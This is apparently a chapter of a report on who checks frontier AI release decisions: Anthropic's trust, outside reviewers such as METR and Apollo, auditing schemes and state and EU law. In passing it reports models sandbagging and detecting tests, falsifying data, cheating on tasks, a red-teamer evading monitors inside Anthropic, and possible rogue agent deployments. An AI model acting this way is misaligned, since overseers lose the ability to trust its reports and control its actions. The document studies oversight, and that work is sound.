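Without the marginal risk comparison, Anthropic would have to stop. Marginal risk therefore plays a major role in the decision on any natural reading, so the board and the Trust must both approve continuing.

The trustees' decision would then depend on whether they believed the figure of 900. If only 400 people could get equivalent help from the rival, Heron would add 0.0012 attacks a year and exceed the limit even on the marginal calculation. Checking the figure requires knowledge of the rival's model, which Heron's developer may know only as an outsider.

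The rule also leaves management some control over whether the trustees get a vote. Anthropic's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls about how to interpret it, so one of the two people who would otherwise decide without the trustees presumably also judges what counts as a "major role". Executives who wanted to avoid a vote would have reason to prefer the estimate of 450 attackers to the estimate of 1,000. GovAI describes a similar problem with Anthropic's earlier policy, under which the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

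Another weakness is that the approval rule, as written, seems to allow Anthropic to release a model to the public on a marginal-risk argument before the trustees vote on the report that covers it. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not tied to a particular release. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, which the approval rule does not mention. The policy does not specify what would happen to a model already in use if the trustees then refused to approve the report. GovAI suggested requiring the board to sign off on any model above a certain level of capability, but Anthropic had not adopted this by version 3.4.

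### External review

On 29 April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The same revision made regular briefings a formal requirement.

Until then, the policy required an external review only if a model had crossed the threshold for automated research and the published report left out important information. GovAI complained that with conditions this narrow, Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". The trustees can now ask for a review of any Risk Report, in public or in private, whatever the model's abilities. The May and July 2026 revisions left these powers unchanged, though the July version clarified that Anthropic may give different sections to different reviewers, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section.

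Anthropic still picks the reviewers. The trustees can reject one who seems too friendly to the company, but they can't appoint their own. Under Anthropic's criteria, reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous abilities and understand how such tests can mislead. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them.

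The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so a review could end as late as 37 days after the trustees first saw the report. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model. For an ordinary Risk Report, the executives will have made their decision before the review starts. When the Trust's approval is necessary, the trustees can wait for the reviewers, because the policy sets no deadline for the trustees to answer. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete external reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may make this a requirement.

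### Independence, expertise and time

The Trust is not publicly known to have delayed, refused or altered a decision about a model. Its visible acts are appointing directors and new trustees. It may have done more in private, but no trustee has given public testimony like that of the OpenAI committee's chair, and outsiders have no evidence yet that the Trust can stop something the executives want to do.

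Anthropic created the Trust mainly so that people with no financial interest in the company could balance the public's interests against those of its stockholders. The company also values the trustees' range of experience, which it describes as covering global health, national security, law, policy and economics. That list omits artificial intelligence, although Anthropic named AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise when it introduced the Trust and again in its registration statement. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body, but "not an AI safety body".

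The criticism matters more for some decisions than for others. In the third version of Heron's report, the trustees would have to judge whether a rival's behaviour is an acceptable reason to exceed the company's own limit. A former central banker is probably as well placed to judge that as an engineer. But if the question is whether the tests behind the report were sound, a former central banker could easily miss a flaw that a specialist would find.

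The trustees appear to have little help with such questions. They depend largely on the company for information, and Anthropic has not announced any technical staff who work for the Trust. The policy does not require Anthropic to send the Trust the board's quarterly updates on possible breaches. The trustees do see the internal criticism of each Risk Report, so they can see where the company's own experts disagree. According to loops, they also get advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. They could make up for some of their lack of expertise by asking a few well-chosen questions and using their power to call in reviewers, if they have the time. Bernanke, for example, also holds a post at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, and will advise Anthropic on its economic research.

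Other critics worry that overseers with no financial stake can be too independent. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's former structure with that of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board kept control of the brand's social mission after Unilever bought the company. In a dispute over one of the board's political decisions, US states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings. A critic told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever, and were hard to remove. Anthropic's trustees would likewise lose no money if they blocked a harmless model, and they might attract far more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

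If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, Anthropic can answer this objection. But the founders could also use that power to overrule trustees who had correctly refused to approve a dangerous model.

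## When outside auditors and evaluators check the decision

Anthropic's trustees can call for an outside review of a Risk Report, but few organisations can carry one out. METR, the nonprofit that surveyed the companies' safety frameworks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Both organisations have tested models before release, but neither can block a release.

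### Testing, reviewing and certifying

Outsiders could help with Heron in three ways. A tester would run the uplift trial or another experiment and report the result to the decision-holder. A reviewer would read the company's argument about the 14-point difference and tell the decision-holder whether the evidence supports it. Only a certifier would have a decision right, because it would decide whether Heron met the standard, and the company could not release the model without its certificate.

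In 2025 most of the outside work was testing. Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations on OpenAI's GPT-5. Apollo also found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately underperformed on some tests and showed strong signs of detecting that it was being tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data or falsely reported finishing a task, though Apollo judged that it probably could not cause a catastrophe by scheming. METR (2025) tested the same model before its release.

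In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's score therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results, so readers cannot know whether the post would otherwise have been harsher.

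Testing the finished model also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Safety also depends heavily on the company's own monitoring, which testers cannot see if they have access only to the model. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested.

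OpenAI describes outside assessments as evidence that supplements its own. No release by Anthropic or OpenAI is known to have depended on outside certification.

### METR's review of the February 2026 Risk Report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again relied on its survey of 16 employees, this time to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR examined that argument in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

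METR received a non-public document containing the survey questions, an internal review of the report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. From an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, it also had written answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version.

Anthropic had written that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. But five of the 16 had at first chosen an answer above the lowest. Anthropic messaged them to clarify and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 out of 16. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think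 Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but warned that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have ticked it, though they are on opposite sides of the 1% cut-off in the earlier example. Even if every employee had ticked this answer, the result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

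METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. The survey's title named the threshold, and the most important question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR did not accept that ruling out full automation was enough, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and wrote all the code while people only chose the direction.

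METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

The review led to modest changes. METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. It expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and to say that the question assumed only "modest" improvements to the tools around the model. METR therefore wrote a second version of the review without those two objections, but recommended the original to readers (METR, 2026). These corrections would make the description of the survey accurate but would not strengthen the survey itself. METR also recommended a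 larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from METR's review and to veto its publication, but did neither. The review took 52 days, however, and METR finished it more than two months after Opus 4.6 was released to the public. The findings could improve the next Risk Report, but came too late to affect the release.

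### A disagreement about a threshold

The next dispute was about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, which depended on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

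In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it found that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning.

METR also made its own estimate of the pace of progress in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal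 opinion. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Some of this disagreement may come from timing, since the Risk Report described July and METR's estimate described October. The rest is about how to treat uncertainty. If the best estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, the chance of having crossed it is roughly even. By the logic of a precautionary designation, Anthropic should then act as if it has crossed. The public statement that progress had not yet doubled gave readers little idea of how close the call was.

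Outsiders know that Anthropic had doubts only because METR had access to the private report, but they cannot check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable for a report on how to do AI research faster, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word instead of Anthropic's. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested its own outside review of the August report but had not done so when Anthropic published it.

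### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator needs access to a company's internal systems to see how it supervises its models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an early attempt to assess whole companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

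One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher needed only modest effort to disable or fool the monitors. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes, so a model that reasons in writing would find it much harder to evade them. Testing the model alone could not have revealed this weakness in the monitoring.

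After the Hugging Face attack, frontier companies promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert their developer's controls. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour measure what they should. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot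 like contract work.

The terms vary a good deal.

| Work | Access and time | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | The model, its raw reasoning and a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR's review of the February Risk Report | Internal documents and written answers, over seven weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto it |
| METR's four-company assessment | Each company's most capable internal models and non-public information, over about a month | Companies could redact their own information or withdraw silently, but could not block the report |
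| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and staff | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed; Apollo can explain how this affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

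Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it harder to report problems that an engineer might mention before anyone has written them down, such as an alarm that colleagues decided to ignore.

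Critics told NPR that this was much less than employee-like access (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

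Transluce's pilot with OpenAI could help the company's Safety and Security Committee more than it helps the public. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings and that Transluce can take disagreements over access directly to the committee. If the committee has no technical staff of its own, as critics suspect, the assessors may be its best independent source of information.

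### An auditing system with four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a more systematic approach. Auditors would check a company's safety and security claims against non-public evidence, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. They would assess risks including deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

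The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
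| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, with still fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, auditors might need to see inside the models, follow how the company trained them, check where its computing power goes, read governance records and interview staff. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

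The levels matter when a company chooses what to show. If Heron's developer ran five versions of a test and shared only the most reassuring result, an AAL-1 auditor might never learn about the other four. An AAL-2 auditor with access to test records and staff would be more likely to find them, but could still miss tests the company had left out of those records. AAL-4 is supposed to rule this out, but nobody yet knows how to do that for a company training models on huge numbers of chips. METR's access in its October assessment of Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, though the assessment covered only one kind of risk.

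Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. METR's February review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had by the time METR finished the review.

Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might do some of the auditing, helped write the paper. They know the practical difficulties well, but they also have something to gain from demand for audits. To keep standards up, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could take away an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. The proposal is modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

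### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose that an audit firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If a critical report makes losing the client 30 percentage points more likely, honesty costs the firm

0.3 × $10 million = $3 million.

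If someone re-checks one audit in five and always catches a false report, the penalty must be more than $15 million to make honest reporting more profitable for the audit firm. If the developer has no say in choosing the auditor, the firm loses no future business by writing a critical report, so a small penalty is enough.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a reform of this kind. Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year trial, which the researchers conducted with the regulator and which involved 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

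About half of the plants stayed in the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee covered proper measurements and left a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a sample of the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

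Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. If every reported violation was real, then out of every 100 plants, 93 passed and 52 of those were over the limit. A pass therefore lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to about 56%, so the regulator learned almost nothing from it.

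Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement was not only due to better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at those that had polluted most. Because the trial introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, it cannot show how much each contributed.

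Much of this design could work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a public body could choose each developer's auditor and pay the auditors from that fund. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to disclose their financial ties with auditors and to use standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

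But an AI model is harder to re-check than a smokestack. An engineer can measure smoke again and compare it with a numerical limit. Two honest evaluators could repeat Heron's uplift trial, get the same 14 points and still disagree about whether that counts as "significant help". A second check would catch an invented test result more easily than a lenient interpretation. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, a second team could repeat the first team's mistake.

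Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors to assign among them, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers and few evaluators who could audit them. Random assignment would have little effect if the same three or four organisations did all the work. A developer would also have to give people it had not chosen access to secrets worth billions of dollars. OpenAI reviews and approves each Transluce employee who takes part in its pilot, partly for security reasons. A public body could do the security checks in advance and keep a list of approved auditors.

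Honest reports on the polluting plants also went to a regulator that could punish or close a plant, which gave owners a reason to clean up. An honest report on an AI model may reach only the company's executives and, in redacted form, the public. Fixing how companies choose and pay auditors would make the reports more truthful, but someone would still need the power to act on them.

### Licensed private verifiers

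Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private organisations some of that power. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that a government set the results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators that show they can achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government would check their performance and withdraw the licences of those that fell short.

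No arrangement now in use divides the decisions this way. The government would set the threshold, and the private regulator would make or approve the decisions about whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are adequate. The regulator could pay technical staff more than a government agency can, and could change its tests without waiting for new legislation.

SB 813, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a similar but voluntary system. The state's attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. The original version would have given developers of certified models a legal defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by the model. The bill did not become law that year.

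Critics object that developers would pick the most lenient verifier, so the others would have to lower their standards to keep customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities issued by the banks that paid for the ratings. Hadfield and Clark answer that verifiers would also have to satisfy the government, since a verifier that let dangerous models through would lose its licence and all its customers.

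Licensing outside verifiers works only if the government can tell a careful one from a lenient one in time. It could compare accident rates for common harms, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose that models approved by a careful verifier have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those approved by a lenient verifier have a 1% chance. After ten years, the careful verifier has a 99% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one 90%. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of verifier the government had licensed.

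The government would therefore have to judge verifiers on how they work. It could repeat some of their tests, study near misses, and give them models with known dangers to see whether they notice. This would make the reply to the objection much stronger, but the government would need its own experts to do it. One of the main reasons for turning to private verifiers is that the government has trouble hiring such experts.

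The legal defence in SB 813 would have added another risk by weakening liability, one of the developer's own reasons to be careful. That might have been worthwhile with a strict verifier, but with a lenient one the public would have lost the benefit of liability in exchange for an unreliable certificate.

### Few evaluators, and dependent ones

All of these schemes need more qualified auditors than exist. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it argued that broad external review was not yet feasible because there were no well-established organisations to do it. GovAI replied that Anthropic could help create them by committing to use them, which would show new organisations that there was demand for their work. Illinois will also create demand by requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028.

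METR does a large share of the current work. It does testing and reviews for the companies, works with the UK's AI Security Institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR's methods miss a danger, companies and governments could both miss it. Hiring more evaluators is difficult because the best ones have skills that AI companies also want. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, a sum no auditing budget could match.

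Nonprofit evaluators can avoid the most obvious conflict by refusing payment. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. METR relies on donors, but AI companies give it free access to models. An evaluator that loses this access cannot do its job, so a company can pressure it even without paying it.

METR has been unusually open about the effect. In its four-company assessment, it let participants leave silently because it needed good working relationships with them. It also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. METR stands by what it published, but because companies could leave silently, readers cannot tell whether another one joined and then left because it disliked the likely findings.

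The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to set minimum conditions for independence in a standard called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its terms at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard. It does not cover evaluators who recently worked for the company or have a job offer from it, and it lets donors to evaluation groups keep their stakes in AI companies secret. Bak-Coleman also argues that it cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

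Better rules could close the gaps on job offers and donors' investments, but evaluators will still hope to be invited back as long as developers can choose whether to give them access.

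## What enacted laws leave to companies and give to regulators

Outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, but a law can compel a developer to show more. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law for frontier models, and the European Union regulates the same models under its AI Act. The three state laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the companies still make every judgment about a particular model. Under the AI Act, the company also judges first, but a regulator can then test the model and require the company to withdraw it.

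California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and the state's House passed it unanimously.

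### Which models and companies the laws cover

The three state laws share two numerical tests. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one that has trained such a model, or started to, and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large developers.

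Neither the compute threshold nor the revenue threshold measures danger. Suppose training Heron took 3 × 10^26 operations. Its developer must publish and follow a safety framework if it had revenue of $600 million last year, but not if it had $400 million. The smaller developer would still have to publish basic facts about Heron, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clauses in all three laws name only large developers. None of the three laws would cover an equally dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

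The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, and has no revenue test. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a company whose model reaches the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject the argument, and can also designate a model below the threshold.

State lawmakers defined a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. But lawmakers let each company define how capable a model must be before it poses such a risk. One developer could set its threshold at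 "significant help" to a science graduate and another at help that a trained virologist would find useful, and both would comply.

### The answers law by law

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the danger threshold | The company | The company | The company | The company, for dangers that the code lists |
| Who judges that a model crossed it | The company | The company | The company; from 2028 an auditor checks whether it followed its framework | The company; the AI Office can run its own evaluation |
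| Who judges the safeguards | The company | The company | The company, with the same audit | The company; the Commission can require more |
| Who can demand evidence | The state receives summaries and incident reports | The same, and a new office can add reporting rules | The state receives summaries and incident reports; the auditor sees unredacted documents | The AI Office can demand documents and access to the model |
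| Who can stop a release | Nobody, under this law | Nobody on safety grounds | Nobody on safety grounds | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a disclosure statement that gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The statement contains nothing about the model's dangers, so officials have no safety grounds for refusing it. A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day.

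New York has gone furthest among the states in building a regulator. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that will administer the law, and large developers will pay the office's costs. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements, such as what a company learned from an incident. The act does not explicitly give it the power to reject a company's framework as too weak.

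### What state officials can learn

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. Under the New York and Illinois laws, the company needs the state's agreement to use a different schedule. None of the three laws gives officials a right to test a model or read the results behind a summary, though an attorney general may be able to obtain those results by subpoena.

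Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the deadline is 24 hours in all three states. But the definition is narrow, and most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception.

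The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much this leaves open. Nobody was reported hurt, and OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, not whether they would deceive the company. Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident therefore depends on whether the agents' methods were deceptive and how much they revealed about catastrophic risk, and a careful lawyer could argue either side.

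Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

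### How a published framework becomes enforceable

Before 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. SB 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they handle ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use. The attorney general can sue a company that does not follow its published framework.

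Suppose Heron's developer has published this rule: "We will run an uplift trial on every new model, and we will not release a model that gives significant help with a biological weapon until filters are in place." The attorney general would have a simple case if the company skipped the trial. But if the company runs the trial, gets the 14-point difference and decides that this is not significant help, the promise about filters never takes effect. The attorney general would then have to persuade a court that the company had misapplied the term "significant help", using evidence on which the company's own biologists disagreed.

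The law therefore works best on promises about procedure, such as running a test, writing a report or consulting a committee. It adds little to a promise that depends on the company's judgment. New York's law is slightly more demanding because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, but a company that describes a discretionary decision in detail still keeps its discretion.

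A company can also change the rule. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. The text seems to allow a developer to raise a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

Another clause covers statements outside the framework. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A company that falsely claimed to have followed a voluntary safety policy could break this clause even if the policy had no legal force. The clause exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exemption.

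### What an Illinois auditor will check

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer in Illinois to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with the law's framework requirements, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The auditor must also examine whether the company has given senior staff enough authority to carry out the framework. This would be the first legal check in the United States on some of the arrangements in earlier sections, including how much real power a safety officer or advisory group has.

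The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and without taking notes. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

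An auditor of Heron's developer could confirm that the company ran the uplift trial, that the right people saw the result and that someone recorded reasons for the decision. The auditor could also object if the decision plainly contradicted the framework. But if the framework's only test was leadership's judgement of whether help was "significant", an honest auditor might have to report full compliance whichever way leadership decided. An annual audit would also usually finish after the release.

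Federal law might replace parts of these state systems, since all three states let a company satisfy some duties by meeting an approved federal standard. Morrison Foerster points out that Illinois will accept only a federal system that also requires independent audits.

### The European procedure

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how developers can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced that month that it would not sign. A company that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

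For a company that has signed, a release involves five steps.

1. **The company defines its tiers.** The code lists four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company describes levels of ability for them and explains what level of risk it will accept.
2. **The company decides whether the risk is acceptable.** It tests the model, considers the safeguards and leaves a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.
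3. **The company reports to the AI Office.** This is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The company gives it a Model Report by about the time the model goes on the market, and does not have to wait for approval. OpenAI considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and updates one sooner if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds.
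4. **The AI Office can investigate.** Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
5. **The Commission can intervene.** Under Article 93 it can require a company to add safeguards when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine.

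Heron's developer could decide that 14 points did not matter and release the model in Europe without filters. The AI Office would receive the developer's reasoning and could repeat the trial. If the office concluded that the model gave real help to would-be attackers, the Commission could require filters or take Heron off the market. State law gives nobody in California, New York or Illinois that power.

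However, the Commission would usually act after a model's release, and a model whose weights anyone can download cannot be effectively recalled. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission would have little power over an accident like the Hugging Face break-in if it involved only an unreleased model.

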